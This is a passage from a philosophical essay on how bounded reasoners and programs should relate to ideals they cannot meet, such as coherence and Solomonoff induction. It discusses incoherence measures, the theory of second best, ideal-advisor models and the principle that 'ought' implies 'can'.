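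Staffel would not regard Joshua's case as a counterexample, because her theory evaluates credences and is not meant to advise people how to change them. Jackson finds this slightly disappointing in a book about limited thinkers, who would like to use the theory to improve their reasoning. This lack of advice also leaves a gap in Zynda's analogy, because a machinist can find out which way to turn the lathe, but a reasoner cannot tell from a degree of incoherence which credence is at fault.

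### Measures that disagree

The distance measure can determine which correction counts as the bigger improvement. Suppose Dana has credences in eleven unrelated claims and their negations. Her credences in one claim and its negation add up to 1.4, and for each of the other ten claims, they add up to 1.1. She has time to correct either the one large error or the ten small ones, and she splits each correction equally between the two credences.

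| What remains | If she corrects the large error | If she corrects the ten small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes still needed (absolute distance) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Straight-line distance (Euclidean distance) | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Largest single change still needed (Chebyshev distance) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sure loss, with one $1 bet on each claim and each negation | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Guaranteed gain in Brier score still forgone | 0.05 | 0.08 |

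Dana should correct the ten small errors if we measure by absolute distance or total betting losses, and the large error if we use any of the other three measures. The ranking by betting losses also depends on how we count them. If we divide the loss by the total stakes and let the bookmaker choose the bets, Dana loses at most 5% after correcting the large error and at most 20% after correcting the small ones, so correcting the large error is now better.

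De Bona and Staffel treat such conflicts as evidence. If a measure of incoherence rewards changes that a good measure of accuracy penalizes, that is a reason to reject one of the two measures. This helps someone who is already confident about how to measure accuracy. Someone who cares about both accuracy and betting losses still has to decide how to weigh them. The ideal doesn't determine the weights, because perfectly coherent credences score zero on every measure of incoherence.

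Comparisons can also change as people learn. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that judgments about which of two incoherent people is more rational depend too much on luck. An invented example shows how this can happen. Before a medical test, a patient has these credences:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total they should add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
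| Negative result | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The only mistake is that the two credences in the top row add up to 0.14 instead of 0.1. Suppose the patient updates in the usual way, by dividing each credence by the total for the result. After a negative result, the new credences are 0.2 in being ill and 0.8 in being healthy, which are coherent. After a positive result, they are 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4, so the error has grown tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.4.

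The usual rule for updating credences is, strictly speaking, undefined for someone whose credences are incoherent. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend an argument about sure losses over time to develop a standard for updating plans that also covers people who start out incoherent. A measure of incoherence at one moment is therefore not enough to predict how well someone will reason from then on.

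### Better methods that are less coherent

So far we have considered improving credences directly. But a bounded system usually has to choose a method for forming them, and a more accurate method may produce more incoherence. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* illustrates this with someone buying one of three cars with automatic transmission.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
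| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A simple method is to buy the cheapest automatic and look at safety only if two prices are exactly equal. This never produces a contradiction, but it always picks car C, however unsafe C is. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences of less than $1,000. That buyer prefers A to B, because the prices are close and A is safer, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer also prefers C to A, which makes the preferences circular.

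The second method is less coherent but generally leads to better choices. A buyer could avoid the circle and still choose sensibly by putting a dollar value on each star and adding everything up, but this takes more effort and requires knowing what a star is worth. The tradeoff between coherence and good choices therefore applies to the methods a limited person might realistically use, not to a fully ideal buyer.

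Correcting an inconsistency can also remove a belief that is probably true. *Imperfection accuracy and structural rationality* (2024) argues that an irrational combination of attitudes can be the best option for imperfect people. Its claim is about agents like us in general, but a familiar case illustrates it. An author has checked 200 independent claims in a book, each 99% likely to be correct. The chance that all of them are correct is only about 13%, so the author believes each claim and also believes that the book contains a mistake. These beliefs are inconsistent. If the author restores consistency by dropping one claim, the remaining beliefs imply that the dropped claim is the mistake, although it is 99% likely to be correct. It seems better to live with the inconsistency or, if there is time, to replace the beliefs with careful credences.

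### The theory of second best

These cases have a well-known counterpart in economics. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem about what to do when one condition of an optimum cannot be met. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, restate it for an outcome whose value depends on two quantities:

$$y=f(x,z)$$

Suppose y is highest when x = x\* and z = z\*, but z\* is impossible. The theorem shows that the best available x may then differ from x\*, and the best available z may not be the one closest to z\*.

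For example, suppose an agent judges all gains and costs to be twice their true size. Offered a deal with a true gain of 10 and a true cost of 12, it compares 20 with 24 and correctly rejects the deal. If only its judgment of costs is corrected, it compares 20 with 12, accepts the deal, and loses 2. Correcting one of its two errors has made its decision worse.

We can see why by writing g for the factor by which the agent multiplies gains and c for the factor by which it multiplies costs. It accepts a deal if

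$$g\times\text{gain}>c\times\text{cost}$$

In the ideal agent, both factors are 1, but an agent with both factors at 2 makes the same choices, because the decision depends only on the ratio of c to g. If g is stuck at 2, the best value for c is also 2. Lowering c to its ideal value of 1 would make the agent accept every deal whose cost is less than twice its gain. A smaller reduction might not cause a mistake at first. In the deal above, the agent chooses correctly until c falls below about 1.67, but if the true cost were 10.5, it would choose wrongly once c fell below about 1.9.

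An engineer who corrected both factors by the same proportion at every step would never cause a bad decision. The agent can therefore approach the ideal safely, but only if the two corrections stay in balance. This resembles the result for coherence, where a step straight towards the nearest coherent credences is safe but other steps may not be. Unlike in that case, the engineer cannot follow the safe path if one of the factors cannot be changed.

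### How general the theorem is

Philosophers often cite Lipsey and Lancaster to dismiss any appeal to approximation, and Hammerton and Patra argue that this misuses the theorem. Some authors write as if it meant that the second-best option will generally violate all the conditions of the best one. It only means that the second-best option need not satisfy them. It also requires a function f without breaks or sharp corners, and it does not apply if the quantities contribute separately:

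$$f(x,z)=g(x)+h(z)$$

Here g and h are any two functions, one for each quantity. The best x is then the same whatever z is, so getting x right is always an improvement.

Hammerton and Patra illustrate the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher David Estlund. One patient needs a cream for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. If the drops are sold out, the cream is still worth using. Another patient needs pill A for a dangerous heart condition and pill B to control A's severe side effects. If B is sold out, taking A alone may be a bad idea. Both patients can meet one of two ideal conditions, but only the second patient's medicines interact.

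Coming closer to an ideal can also be useless because some benefits come only from reaching it. Hammerton and Patra's example is someone who should ideally put $1,000 into a retirement fund but has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, paying in $900 is nearly as good. If it adds $1,000 only to contributions of at least $1,000, the $900 earns nothing extra and might be better spent elsewhere. Universal reliability is also all-or-nothing, since computable approximations of Solomonoff induction never have it, however close their forecasts are to the ideal ones.

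The remaining dispute is about how widely the lesson applies. As Hammerton and Patra report, David Wiens argues in a 2020 paper that the theorem holds only when a specific type of constraint prevents the ideal, and that many who cite it overlook this. He also shows that the theorem can apply outside economics if a problem has the right mathematical form. Hammerton and Patra agree that people rely on it too much, but they attribute this to the value function, which often lacks the required form, as in a choice between cars of different colors.

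Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem. He describes a principle called Superset, according to which satisfying more of the conditions in a valuable set is always better than satisfying fewer. The fallacy of approximation is to infer from the value of the whole set that this principle holds for its parts. The example of the two pills is enough to refute that inference. Hammerton and Patra consider this account an improvement but think it has serious flaws. They hold that reasoning by approximation can go wrong in several different ways and that it is often legitimate.

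Their more modest view seems right, and it explains why Zynda's project succeeds in some places and not in others. Dana's eleven pairs of credences are about unrelated claims, so correcting one pair never makes another worse, and the guaranteed gains in accuracy add up. But gains and costs enter the same decision, so correcting only one of them can do harm. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, who defends ideal norms in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, also grants that minimizing distance from the ideal "may not always be better". So before using an ideal as a target, one has to know which of its parts interact, and this may not be clear from the ideal's definition.

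### Professor Procrastinate

The other unmet conditions may concern what an agent will do later. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish, even though he is able to. If he declines, the editor will find someone else, who will write a decent review on time.

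Suppose the professor's review would be worth 10, the other reviewer's 6, and no review 0. An ideal professor would accept and write the review. If the real professor also accepts but never writes it, the result is 0, whereas declining would give 6. If he has a probability p of finishing, accepting has an expected value of 10p, so it is the better choice only if p is above 0.6.

Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline. Their view is called actualism because it judges an option by what the agent would actually do after choosing it. They also hold that he ought to accept and write, since that is the best thing he could do, even though he ought not to accept. Possibilists reject this combination and hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and his laziness can't excuse him from it.

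Possibilist advice predictably leads to the worst result, while actualism lets people escape a duty by being the kind of person who would not carry it out. Distinguishing how good the professor's choice is from how much he is to blame partly reconciles the two views. Declining is better for an editor who wants a review, but the professor can still be at fault for being someone who has to decline.

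The two views agree about a system that lacks the time or memory to finish a plan, because possibilists consider only courses of action that the agent could complete. On both views, a weak chess player who cannot work out how to follow up a sacrifice should not begin it. The views can disagree only when the agent could do better but won't, as when the player could work out the follow-up with more effort but won't make that effort.

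### Imitating an ideal self and taking its advice

Asking what a perfectly rational version of an agent would do may not avoid these problems, because the change that makes the agent perfect may also change the situation that the question was about. In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Suppose people have reason to do exactly what they would do if they were perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person would not need a course in logic and would not take one, so nobody would have a reason to take one.

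Michael Smith, a philosopher who analyzes reasons in terms of what people would want if they were fully rational, uses an example from Gary Watson. A man has just lost a humiliating game of squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of him would calmly cross the court and shake the winner's hand. If the real man tries to do the same, he may lose control when he gets close, so he should walk away instead.

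Smith therefore distinguishes two ways to use an ideal self. On the example model, people should do what their ideal self would do in its own circumstances. On the advice model, they should do what their ideal self would want them to do in their actual circumstances, including their weaknesses. In the squash case, the advice model tells the angry player to leave, because his ideal self would want him to.

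The advice model handles the agent that exaggerates gains. If the agent imitated its ideal self, which judges costs correctly, it would stop doubling costs and lose 2. But an adviser who knew that the agent would keep doubling gains would tell it to keep doubling costs too. Similarly, an ideal reasoner adds long columns of figures in its head, but it would advise a human to use a calculator and check the result.

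Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, extended the standard models of ideal reasoners to ask whether imperfect reasoners should form new credences in the same way, and concluded that following the ideal rules does not always lead to the best outcome. For example, suppose someone has credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in three horses winning a race, one of which must win. To work out how likely it is that one of the first two will win, an ideal reasoner could add the first two credences or subtract the third from 1, and would get the same answer. This person gets 0.9 by the first rule and 0.7 by the second. Lowering each of the three credences equally until they add up to 1 gives about 0.77. An imperfect reasoner may need to make such a repair before using the ideal rules.

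The advice model has limits too, since it doesn't decide between actualism and possibilism. An adviser who treats the professor's procrastination as a fact about his circumstances will want him to decline, while one who treats it as something he can still change may want him to accept. Someone has to specify which weaknesses the adviser takes as given. Taking them all as given would rule out ever recommending that he overcome one, but if the adviser takes none as given, the advice is just to do what the adviser would do.

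It is also hard to know what the adviser would say. *The comparison problem for approximating epistemic ideals* raises the related worry that a person's ideal counterpart sometimes cannot have the same evidence as the person, and concludes that people then cannot compare themselves with their counterpart. For instance, a student may have good evidence that she has made a mistake in arithmetic. A version of her that never makes such mistakes cannot have this evidence about itself, but it could have it about her, so it could use the evidence as an adviser but not as a role model. The student still has to work out the advice with her own limited mind, though, and if she could do that reliably, she would have less need for an adviser.

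### Whether there is one ideal self

The advice model assumes that there is one ideal version of each person to consult. This assumption is harmless for arithmetic, since every ideal calculator gives the same answer, but it is much less clearly harmless for questions of value. According to idealizing subjectivism, something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. Christiano's long deliberation and Ku's program are exact definitions based on a similar idea.

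The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been attracted to this view, and one of his examples shows its appeal. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot without feelings. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Asking what he would want with better information explains how he can be wrong about what to value, without assuming that values exist independently of what anyone cares about.

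Carlsmith doubts that this extends to a single standard for everything a person values. He first considers a robot whose goal of maximizing paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. We could make this robot much more intelligent and check that the goal stayed the same, but we wouldn't need to idealize it to find out what it values, because we could read the goal. Humans have no such place in their heads. Their feelings, habits and opinions partly conflict, and the idealization is supposed to turn them into consistent values. We therefore can't test an idealization by checking whether it preserved the person's true values, because on this view the true values are whatever it produces.

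Different procedures may then produce different values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns readers into egoists, and would do so to an altruist who is deciding whether to read it. A procedure that includes the novel would turn the altruist into an egoist, while one that leaves it out may not. The egoist would regard the novel as a source of insight, but the altruist might regard it as brainwashing.

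More information might not resolve this, because a fully informed person might be almost unrecognizable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light, for reasons he could not understand, and warns him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether it has discovered something precious or has just become alien to him. If values depend only on the right idealization, no independent fact about what is good can settle the question.

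Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right idealization procedure and finds problems with all of them. We could choose a procedure, such as giving the person full information, without regard to their own attitudes, but we would then need to explain why it has authority over them. We could use the person's actual attitudes to decide what counts as an improvement, much as Ku's program uses higher-order criteria, but the person's attitudes may conflict or may not cover cases like the novel. Or we could use the attitudes of the person's idealized self, but this is circular, because we would need to know the right idealization before we could consult that self.

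Smith answers that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. If so, the choice between reasonable procedures would matter little. But idealizing subjectivism gives no reason to expect convergence, and Carlsmith thinks that even perfectly consistent people could end up wanting things that most of us find absurd or terrible. Anyone who appeals to convergence therefore needs a separate argument about what rationality requires people to want.

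If idealization doesn't converge on a single ideal self, it may be unclear whether a change in someone's values brings them closer to their ideal. Suppose the altruist raises her giving from a tenth of her income to a fifth. This moves her towards one of her possible ideal selves and away from the other. Measuring distance more exactly would not help, because the two distances are to different targets.

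Carlsmith concludes that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give various hypothetical versions of themselves. He does not think they can wait for one of those versions to tell them what to value. Idealization still has some practical use. Every reasonable idealization of Alfred would know that his puppy is a robot, so Alfred can correct that mistake without first deciding which idealization to trust.

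## Whether 'ought implies can' undermines ideals that no one can meet

Even if everyone agreed on a single ideal, it might have no authority over a system that cannot meet it. This worry rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can". People usually associate the principle with Kant, but Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, mentions that others trace it back to Pelagius and Augustine, and that Roman law had a similar maxim. Used against uncomputable ideals, it gives the following argument:

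1. A system ought to do something only if it can do it.
2. No computable system can conform to an uncomputable ideal.
3. So the ideal is not a requirement on any computable system.
4. What is not a requirement gives no guidance, so the ideal gives none.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if "can" means the same thing in both. A person who cannot swim seems to have no duty to swim out to a drowning child. But it is less obvious that people who cannot find the contradiction in their beliefs are rational to keep it.

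### Obligations to do the impossible

Vranas defends "ought implies can" for obligations to act. In his version, an agent can do something if it has the ability and the opportunity to do it. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Success need not be likely, so a chess player may be able to beat someone who usually beats her. But a person who does not know how to play chess cannot play it, even if she could move the pieces in a way that happened to follow the rules.

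He argues that if an agent has an obligation to do something, it has a reason to do it. A reason for action is always a reason for one of the agent's potential actions, just as a reason for belief is a reason for a potential belief. An agent's potential actions are, by definition, those it has the ability and opportunity to perform. He concludes that an agent has obligations only to do what it can.

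Vranas expects the link between reasons and potential actions to be the most controversial step. He argues that if people had a reason to do whatever would be good for them, a woman would have a reason to run faster than light when nothing slower could save her baby from a train. Bart Streumer also holds that nobody has a reason to do the impossible. Critics point out that people alive during slavery had reasons to prevent it. They imagine that Jane somehow becomes able to travel back in time and prevents slavery, and they say it would be wrong to claim that she acted without reason. Streumer agrees, but replies that she would have a reason to prevent slavery because she had become able to do so.

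The best-known counterexamples concern people who make themselves unable to do what they promised. A student who promised a paper by 9 a.m. goes to the movies instead, and at 8:57 has written nothing. If "ought" implies "can", she escapes the obligation by making it impossible to fulfil, which seems too easy. Vranas holds that the obligation has lapsed by 8:57, but that she is still to blame for going to the movies and deserves to fail the course.

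Vranas supports this with an example. You promised to return a friend's rare book by 9 a.m., but you left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get a chance to buy the only other copy, and your friend would be almost as happy with it. You clearly ought to buy it and hand it over. If you were still obligated to return the original by nine, you would have to deliver both copies, and nobody thinks you ought to do that. The original obligation must therefore have lapsed before its deadline. Vranas admits that this doesn't rule out every counterexample, but he thinks it shifts the burden of proof to his opponents.

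Another objection appeals to how people speak. Most defenders think the principle is true because of the concepts that "ought" and "can" express. If competent speakers readily apply "ought" to people who cannot comply, that conceptual link is doubtful, and Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) claim in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* that evidence refutes the principle. Vranas, however, distinguishes what is natural to say from what someone has an obligation to do. In his example, a man due to marry a woman in Boston at 9 a.m. calls her at 8:57 from a plane to Seattle. She might well say that he ought to be there by nine, but if he then asked what he should do, she would tell him to come back as soon as he could. Her "ought" is better understood as blame, or as a statement of what would have been fitting.

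This reply preserves "ought implies can" by accepting that it does not apply to every kind of "ought." The usual example is "Everyone ought to be happy," which does not give anyone a task. Someone who holds that beliefs ought to be consistent could mean it in the same way. The four-step argument would then rule out the ideal as an obligation but not as a standard of evaluation.

### Beliefs that people cannot help

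"Ought implies can" is harder to apply to ideals of belief, such as coherence and Solomonoff induction. In 1988 the philosopher William Alston argued that people have too little voluntary control over their beliefs for talk of duties to believe to make sense. Nobody could decide to believe that the United States is still a British colony, even if offered a fortune. If "ought" requires voluntary control, it would follow that nobody ever ought to believe anything.

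Richard Feldman replied in 2001 that an "ought" can apply to people because of their role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, even if they are incapable of it. In the same way, believers ought to follow their evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Feldman and Earl Conee had already argued in 1985 that some standards exceed normal human limits. It illustrates their view with Belinda, who has strong evidence that her son committed a crime but finds it so disturbing that she cannot assess it properly. Many people would say she ought to believe he is guilty.

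*Why Ideal Epistemology?* gives a more extreme case. People with somatoparaphrenia have the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else. When shown proof that the limb is theirs, they invent elaborate stories about whose it is. They cannot have rational beliefs about which limbs are theirs, yet their beliefs seem a clear example of irrationality. But in another sense these patients can form the right belief, because they have the ideas needed to think "this is my limb": the idea of a limb and the idea of something being their own. Carr therefore does not conclude that the principle is false.

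The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood similarly holds, in *Rational 'ought' implies 'can'* (2013), that every kind of "ought" implies some kind of "can", though there are many kinds of both. The "ought" of rationality concerns an agent's beliefs and intentions at a particular time and the reasoning behind them, rather than how the agent acts. If so, a better test of what the agent can believe might be whether its reasoning could lead from its evidence to the belief. It would be a mistake to ask what the agent could believe at will. Belinda might pass the better test, since people often reason their way to painful conclusions.

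None of these cases involves a standard that nobody can meet. Someone other than Belinda could assess her evidence, and almost everyone knows which limbs are theirs. Feldman and Conee's other examples are a grade that most students cannot reach and a level of artistic excellence that no normal person can reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it would be unreasonable for a teacher to set a standard no student could ever meet, and that an artistic standard beyond every possible human would be odd. It also quotes Paul Thagard's view that principles of reasoning should not demand more than "the general psychological abilities of human beings". Belinda's case is compatible with Thagard's principle, but an uncomputable ideal violates it. So these cases show that an "ought" can still apply to an individual who cannot meet it, but that is not enough to defend uncomputable ideals.

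### Carr's account of "ought"

A more general defence of ideals appeals to the meaning of "ought". Carr uses a theory by the linguist Angelika Kratzer, on which the context of a sentence determines how to rank possibilities from better to worse and which circumstances to hold fixed. An agent ought to do something if it does so in all the best possibilities compatible with those circumstances.

For example, Kerry's library books are due at 6:00 p.m., so she ought to return them by then. But at 5:40 she is an hour's drive away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, though she can't do both things. They use the same ranking, in which returning the books on time is best, returning them late and paying the fine is worse, and not paying is worse still. The second statement also holds fixed that Kerry is an hour away, which rules out returning them on time.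 In general, holding more facts fixed lowers the standard.

Carr thinks ideal and non-ideal norms of belief share one ranking, but only non-ideal norms hold fixed some of the believer's limits, such as memory and computing power. Ideally, you ought to remember and take account of all the evidence you have ever had. If you do forget some, your credences ought to fit the evidence you remember. As we hold fewer limits fixed, the non-ideal "ought" turns into the ideal one.

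This gives a direct reply to the four-step argument. The best open possibility is always an open one, so every "ought" implies some "can". But the "can" implied by ideal norms is very weak, and may require little more than that the thing happens in some possible world. The claim that bounded systems cannot conform to an ideal usually holds their limits fixed, which makes "can" more demanding. The argument then uses "can" in one sense in step 1 and another in step 2.

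We can test the account on predictors by ranking them according to the range of computable sources on which they are reliable.

| What we hold fixed | The best open possibility |
|---|---|
| Nothing about computation | A universally reliable predictor, such as Solomonoff's |
| The predictor is a program | None, because every program has a better one |
| The program has at most 1,000 bits and may take a million steps per forecast | At least one program that no other allowed program beats |
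| The program already installed has to make the forecast | Whatever that program does |

In the second row, no program is best. For any program p, Putnam's diagonal argument gives a sequence that defeats it. A new program can predict that sequence until the data depart from it, and then do whatever p does. The new program is reliable wherever p was, and on that sequence too. Because every program can be improved this way, "do what happens in the best possibilities" has no sensible application. To get a best option, we have to fix more limits, as in the third row, and nothing about prediction itself determines whether the limit should be 1,000 bits or 2,000.

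### Norms that do not depend on convention

Even if ideal norms apply to people, studying them might be pointless. Carr mentions Amartya Sen's objection that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which mountain is the world's tallest. She replies that only ideal norms are "normatively robust", meaning that they depend on neither convention nor an arbitrary choice of context.

She thinks convention affects non-ideal norms because the purpose of these norms is to let people trust one another's conclusions. Suppose one person needs to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, to be 80% confident that all quokkas have them, while another needs only 19. Perhaps neither threshold is better, but the two people can rely on each other's reports more easily if they share one, much as drivers benefit from agreeing on which side of the road to use.

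Limited minds also have to choose which valid steps of reasoning to accept. Carr describes a fictional Lagrange who goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but people would call his belief a lucky guess. Sinan Dogramaci has argued that a community of limited reasoners can share and check only a small set of rules, and that several such sets would work equally well. A non-ideal standard may therefore prohibit an inference that an ideal one allows. The rules must also be simple enough for a whole population to agree on, which arbitrarily excludes more inferences.

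The choice of what to hold fixed is similarly arbitrary. People excuse poor memory and slow calculation but not wishful thinking or an inflated view of one's own driving, though the last two may be just as universal and hard to correct. In ethics, people adjust duties to individual means, so that only a billionaire can have a duty to give away billions, but in judging rationality they make no allowance for a particular conspiracy theorist who cannot think otherwise. Besch (2011), in *Factualism, Normativism and the Bounds of Normativity*, argues more generally that applying "ought implies can" depends on normative considerations. If so, the principle is not a neutral test, because facts about ability alone cannot settle how it applies.

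Carr's argument works better for logic than for Solomonoff induction. An ideal reasoner can accept every valid inference, so it doesn't need a convention to select some of them. But each universal machine gives a different Solomonoff prior, and universal reliability doesn't favor any of them. If a community had to pick one, its choice would be conventional, just like the quokka threshold. Carr grants in a footnote that theories that single out one correct set of credences for each body of evidence might count as partly non-ideal for this reason. By her test, universal reliability may be a robust ideal, but the exact forecasts of any particular Solomonoff predictor are not.

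Robustness also does not fully answer the objection from Sen's hiker example. It gives philosophers a reason to study the top of the ranking, where they can learn what makes a belief good, but someone choosing between two ordinary forecasting programs needs to know about the lower part. Carr explicitly says that the ideal rules do not determine that part.

A reply, *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), in press at the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, disputes her conclusion. It argues that anyone who wants robust norms has to check whether the central results about idealized reasoners also hold in other contexts, and that capturing the fundamental nature of norms for belief requires the kind of frameworks that non-ideal epistemology uses.

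In the call for checking, "robust" seems to have a different sense, closer to what scientists mean when they call a result robust because it survives changes in their assumptions. The call is well supported in that sense. Universal reliability holds for Solomonoff's predictor but not for any computable approximation of it, and Konek's example of Joshua shows that a guaranteed gain in accuracy can come with a worse decision. However, a norm could fail this test and still be free of convention, so these examples do not refute Carr's own claim.

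The claim about frameworks is more fundamental. The paper's keywords include constrained optimization, which means finding the best option within given limits, and ideal rationality can be seen as the special case without limits. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) also treats the second-best case as a subject in its own right. Carr's theory already has this general form, since "ought" always selects the best of the open possibilities. The remaining dispute is whether the special case reveals more about good reasoning than the general case does. The table of predictors gives some support to both sides, because a best predictor exists when we drop all limits on computation and also when we impose enough of them.

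### What no program can do

Some limits hold only for human beings or present-day computers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Christopher Cherniak's calculation that someone with 140 logically independent beliefs would have about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to check for consistency. A supercomputer that checked 10¹⁸ combinations per second would take more than 40 million billion years. But the list is finite, so a program could complete it in principle. Kant sometimes argued from "ought" to "can", inferring people's powers from their duties. He might have been right about human willpower, but the same inference fails for a program and the halting problem, because there is a proof that no program can solve it.

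In *Belief First*, Huber uses "ought implies can" to defend the study of ideal agents. He defines an ideal agent as one that can perform any physically possible action, so the principle places no further limit on what such an agent ought to believe. He chooses physical possibility because technology may one day enable people or computer programs to do what they cannot do now, but it will never enable them to do what is physically impossible.

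This defence applies more easily to Cherniak's checks than to uncomputable ideals. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, no physical process could carry out Solomonoff induction, so it would not be a norm even for Huber's ideal agents. Huber also assumes that ideal agents believe all logical truths, but it is not clear that this is always physically possible.

Coherence raises the same difficulty. No program can give coherent credences to all statements of arithmetic while being certain of the basic axioms. If one could, another program could go through the statements one by one and add either the statement or its negation to a list, choosing one that still has a positive probability together with everything already on the list. The list would be consistent and would settle every question in arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such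 a list.

Another difference between people and programs affects Carr's reply. A person given a perfect memory or a device that solved the halting problem would arguably still be the same person. But a program that gave different outputs would be a different program, so we cannot remove its limits and keep the same program. It therefore makes more sense to apply an uncomputable norm to the computer running the program or to the designer who chose it, since either might conceivably have had access to something better.

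### Right answers that nobody can recognize

Step 2 is true only of a whole policy, meaning the right answer to every possible question. For any finite set of questions, some program stores the right answers, as with AIXI's lookup table for ten cycles.

Suppose a computer has to determine which of 1,000 programs halt. If it guessed each answer separately, its chance of getting them all right would be about one in 10³⁰¹. It can do far better by guessing only how many halt, from 0 to 1,000. It then runs all the programs side by side until that many have halted, and answers that the rest never will. If it picks the number at random, its chance of getting every answer right is one in 1,001. If the guess is too low, at least one answer is wrong, and if it is too high, the computer waits forever. If the guess is correct, all the answers are right, but the procedure gives the computer no way to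 confirm this.

Whether such a system "can" give the right answers depends on what "can" means. If it means being physically able to output them, the system can, and the principle leaves its obligation to do so in place. On Vranas's definition, the system lacks the knowledge that ability requires, like the person who happens to move the chess pieces legally. The principle then cancels the obligation even for a single question, if the system has no way to find the answer.

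Many philosophers accept some form of the agglomeration principle, that an agent who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. For any finite set of halting questions, some program outputs all the right answers. But if obligations also combine in this way over infinitely many questions, a system that ought to answer each halting question ought to answer them all, which no program can do. Someone who keeps the weaker sense of "can" must therefore deny that obligations always combine in the infinite case. This matters little for bounded systems, which will only ever face a finite number of questions.

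### Beating a chess champion

Frances Howard-Snyder raised a similar problem in 1997 for objective consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would have had better consequences, whatever the agent knew. She imagines that something important, such as another person's career, depends on her beating the chess champion Anatoly Karpov. She tries and fails. Winning would have had the best consequences, so the theory seems to imply that she ought to have won. But she is a beginner and cannot beat Karpov, so she concludes that the theory conflicts with "ought implies can".

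Consequentialists can reply that their theory compares only the acts available to the agent. It does not require anyone to travel back in time, however good the results would be. Nor does it require an agent to beat Karpov at chess if that act is not available to her.

A chess player who lost may still have had every move in a winning game available to her, since she could have picked up each piece and put it on the right square. If a game lasts 40 moves and there are about 30 legal moves at each turn, the chance of playing one particular sequence at random is about one in 10⁵⁹, but nothing physically prevents it. If this counts as being able to win, the theory can require her to win. If it does not, winning was not an option and the theory does not require it. The theory is consistent with "ought implies can" in both cases, as long as "can" keeps the same meaning, so the argument does not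 seem to show a conflict.

But each answer has a drawback. If the player ought to have played the winning moves, this "ought" could not help her choose them. If her ignorance made winning unavailable, what she ought to have done depended on what she knew, which objective consequentialism was meant to avoid. An uncomputable ideal leads to the same choice. It may require individual answers that a system could give only by luck, or it may require only what the system knows how to find out, so that the requirements depend on the system's knowledge as well as the ideal.

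### Standards that guide without being requirements

Suppose that no computable system can conform to the ideal, in the relevant sense of "can", and so none is obliged to. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, discuss a version of the principle on which people ought to do something only if it is feasible. On this version, infeasibility removes an obligation to do something but doesn't create an obligation not to do it. So the argument doesn't make it wrong to aim at the ideal.

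"Ought implies can" may also apply more to blame than to correctness. *Obligation, Ability and the Deduction of Freedom* reports that the philosopher Robert Stern examined several uses of the principle and found that they support "blame implies can" but not "right implies can". A forecaster who misses an undiscoverable pattern is not to blame, but the forecast is still wrong. On Stern's view, human limits can refute a theory of whom to blame but not a theory of what is right.

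Other requirements can also still apply after the demand for perfection is dropped. *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* (Vranas 2018) gives the example of an obligation to vaccinate someone tomorrow if you synthesize a vaccine today. You may be unable to do either, but you can still obey the obligation by not making a vaccine. Carr's rule for people who have forgotten some of their evidence has the same form. So does a ban on contradictory beliefs, which you can obey by having very few beliefs. But a forecaster who has to announce a probability in every round can't comply by abstaining.

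Step 4 assumes that a standard guides a system only by being a requirement on it. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales explained in 1971 why this is false of utilitarianism. Critics had objected that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act before performing it. Bales answered that utilitarianism can be an account of what makes acts right without being a method for deciding what to do. The best method might be to follow a few simple rules. Finding out which method does best by a given standard takes evidence.

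Whether a standard can guide people seems to depend less on whether they can meet it than on whether they can recognize some of the ways of failing it. An investor is physically able to follow the rule "Buy only shares that will rise", and on some views ought to, but the rule is useless as advice because the investor can't tell in advance which shares will rise. The rule that a book should contain no errors gives a proofreader clear guidance, even if no long book has ever met it, because the proofreader can recognize an error on finding one and each correction improves the book.

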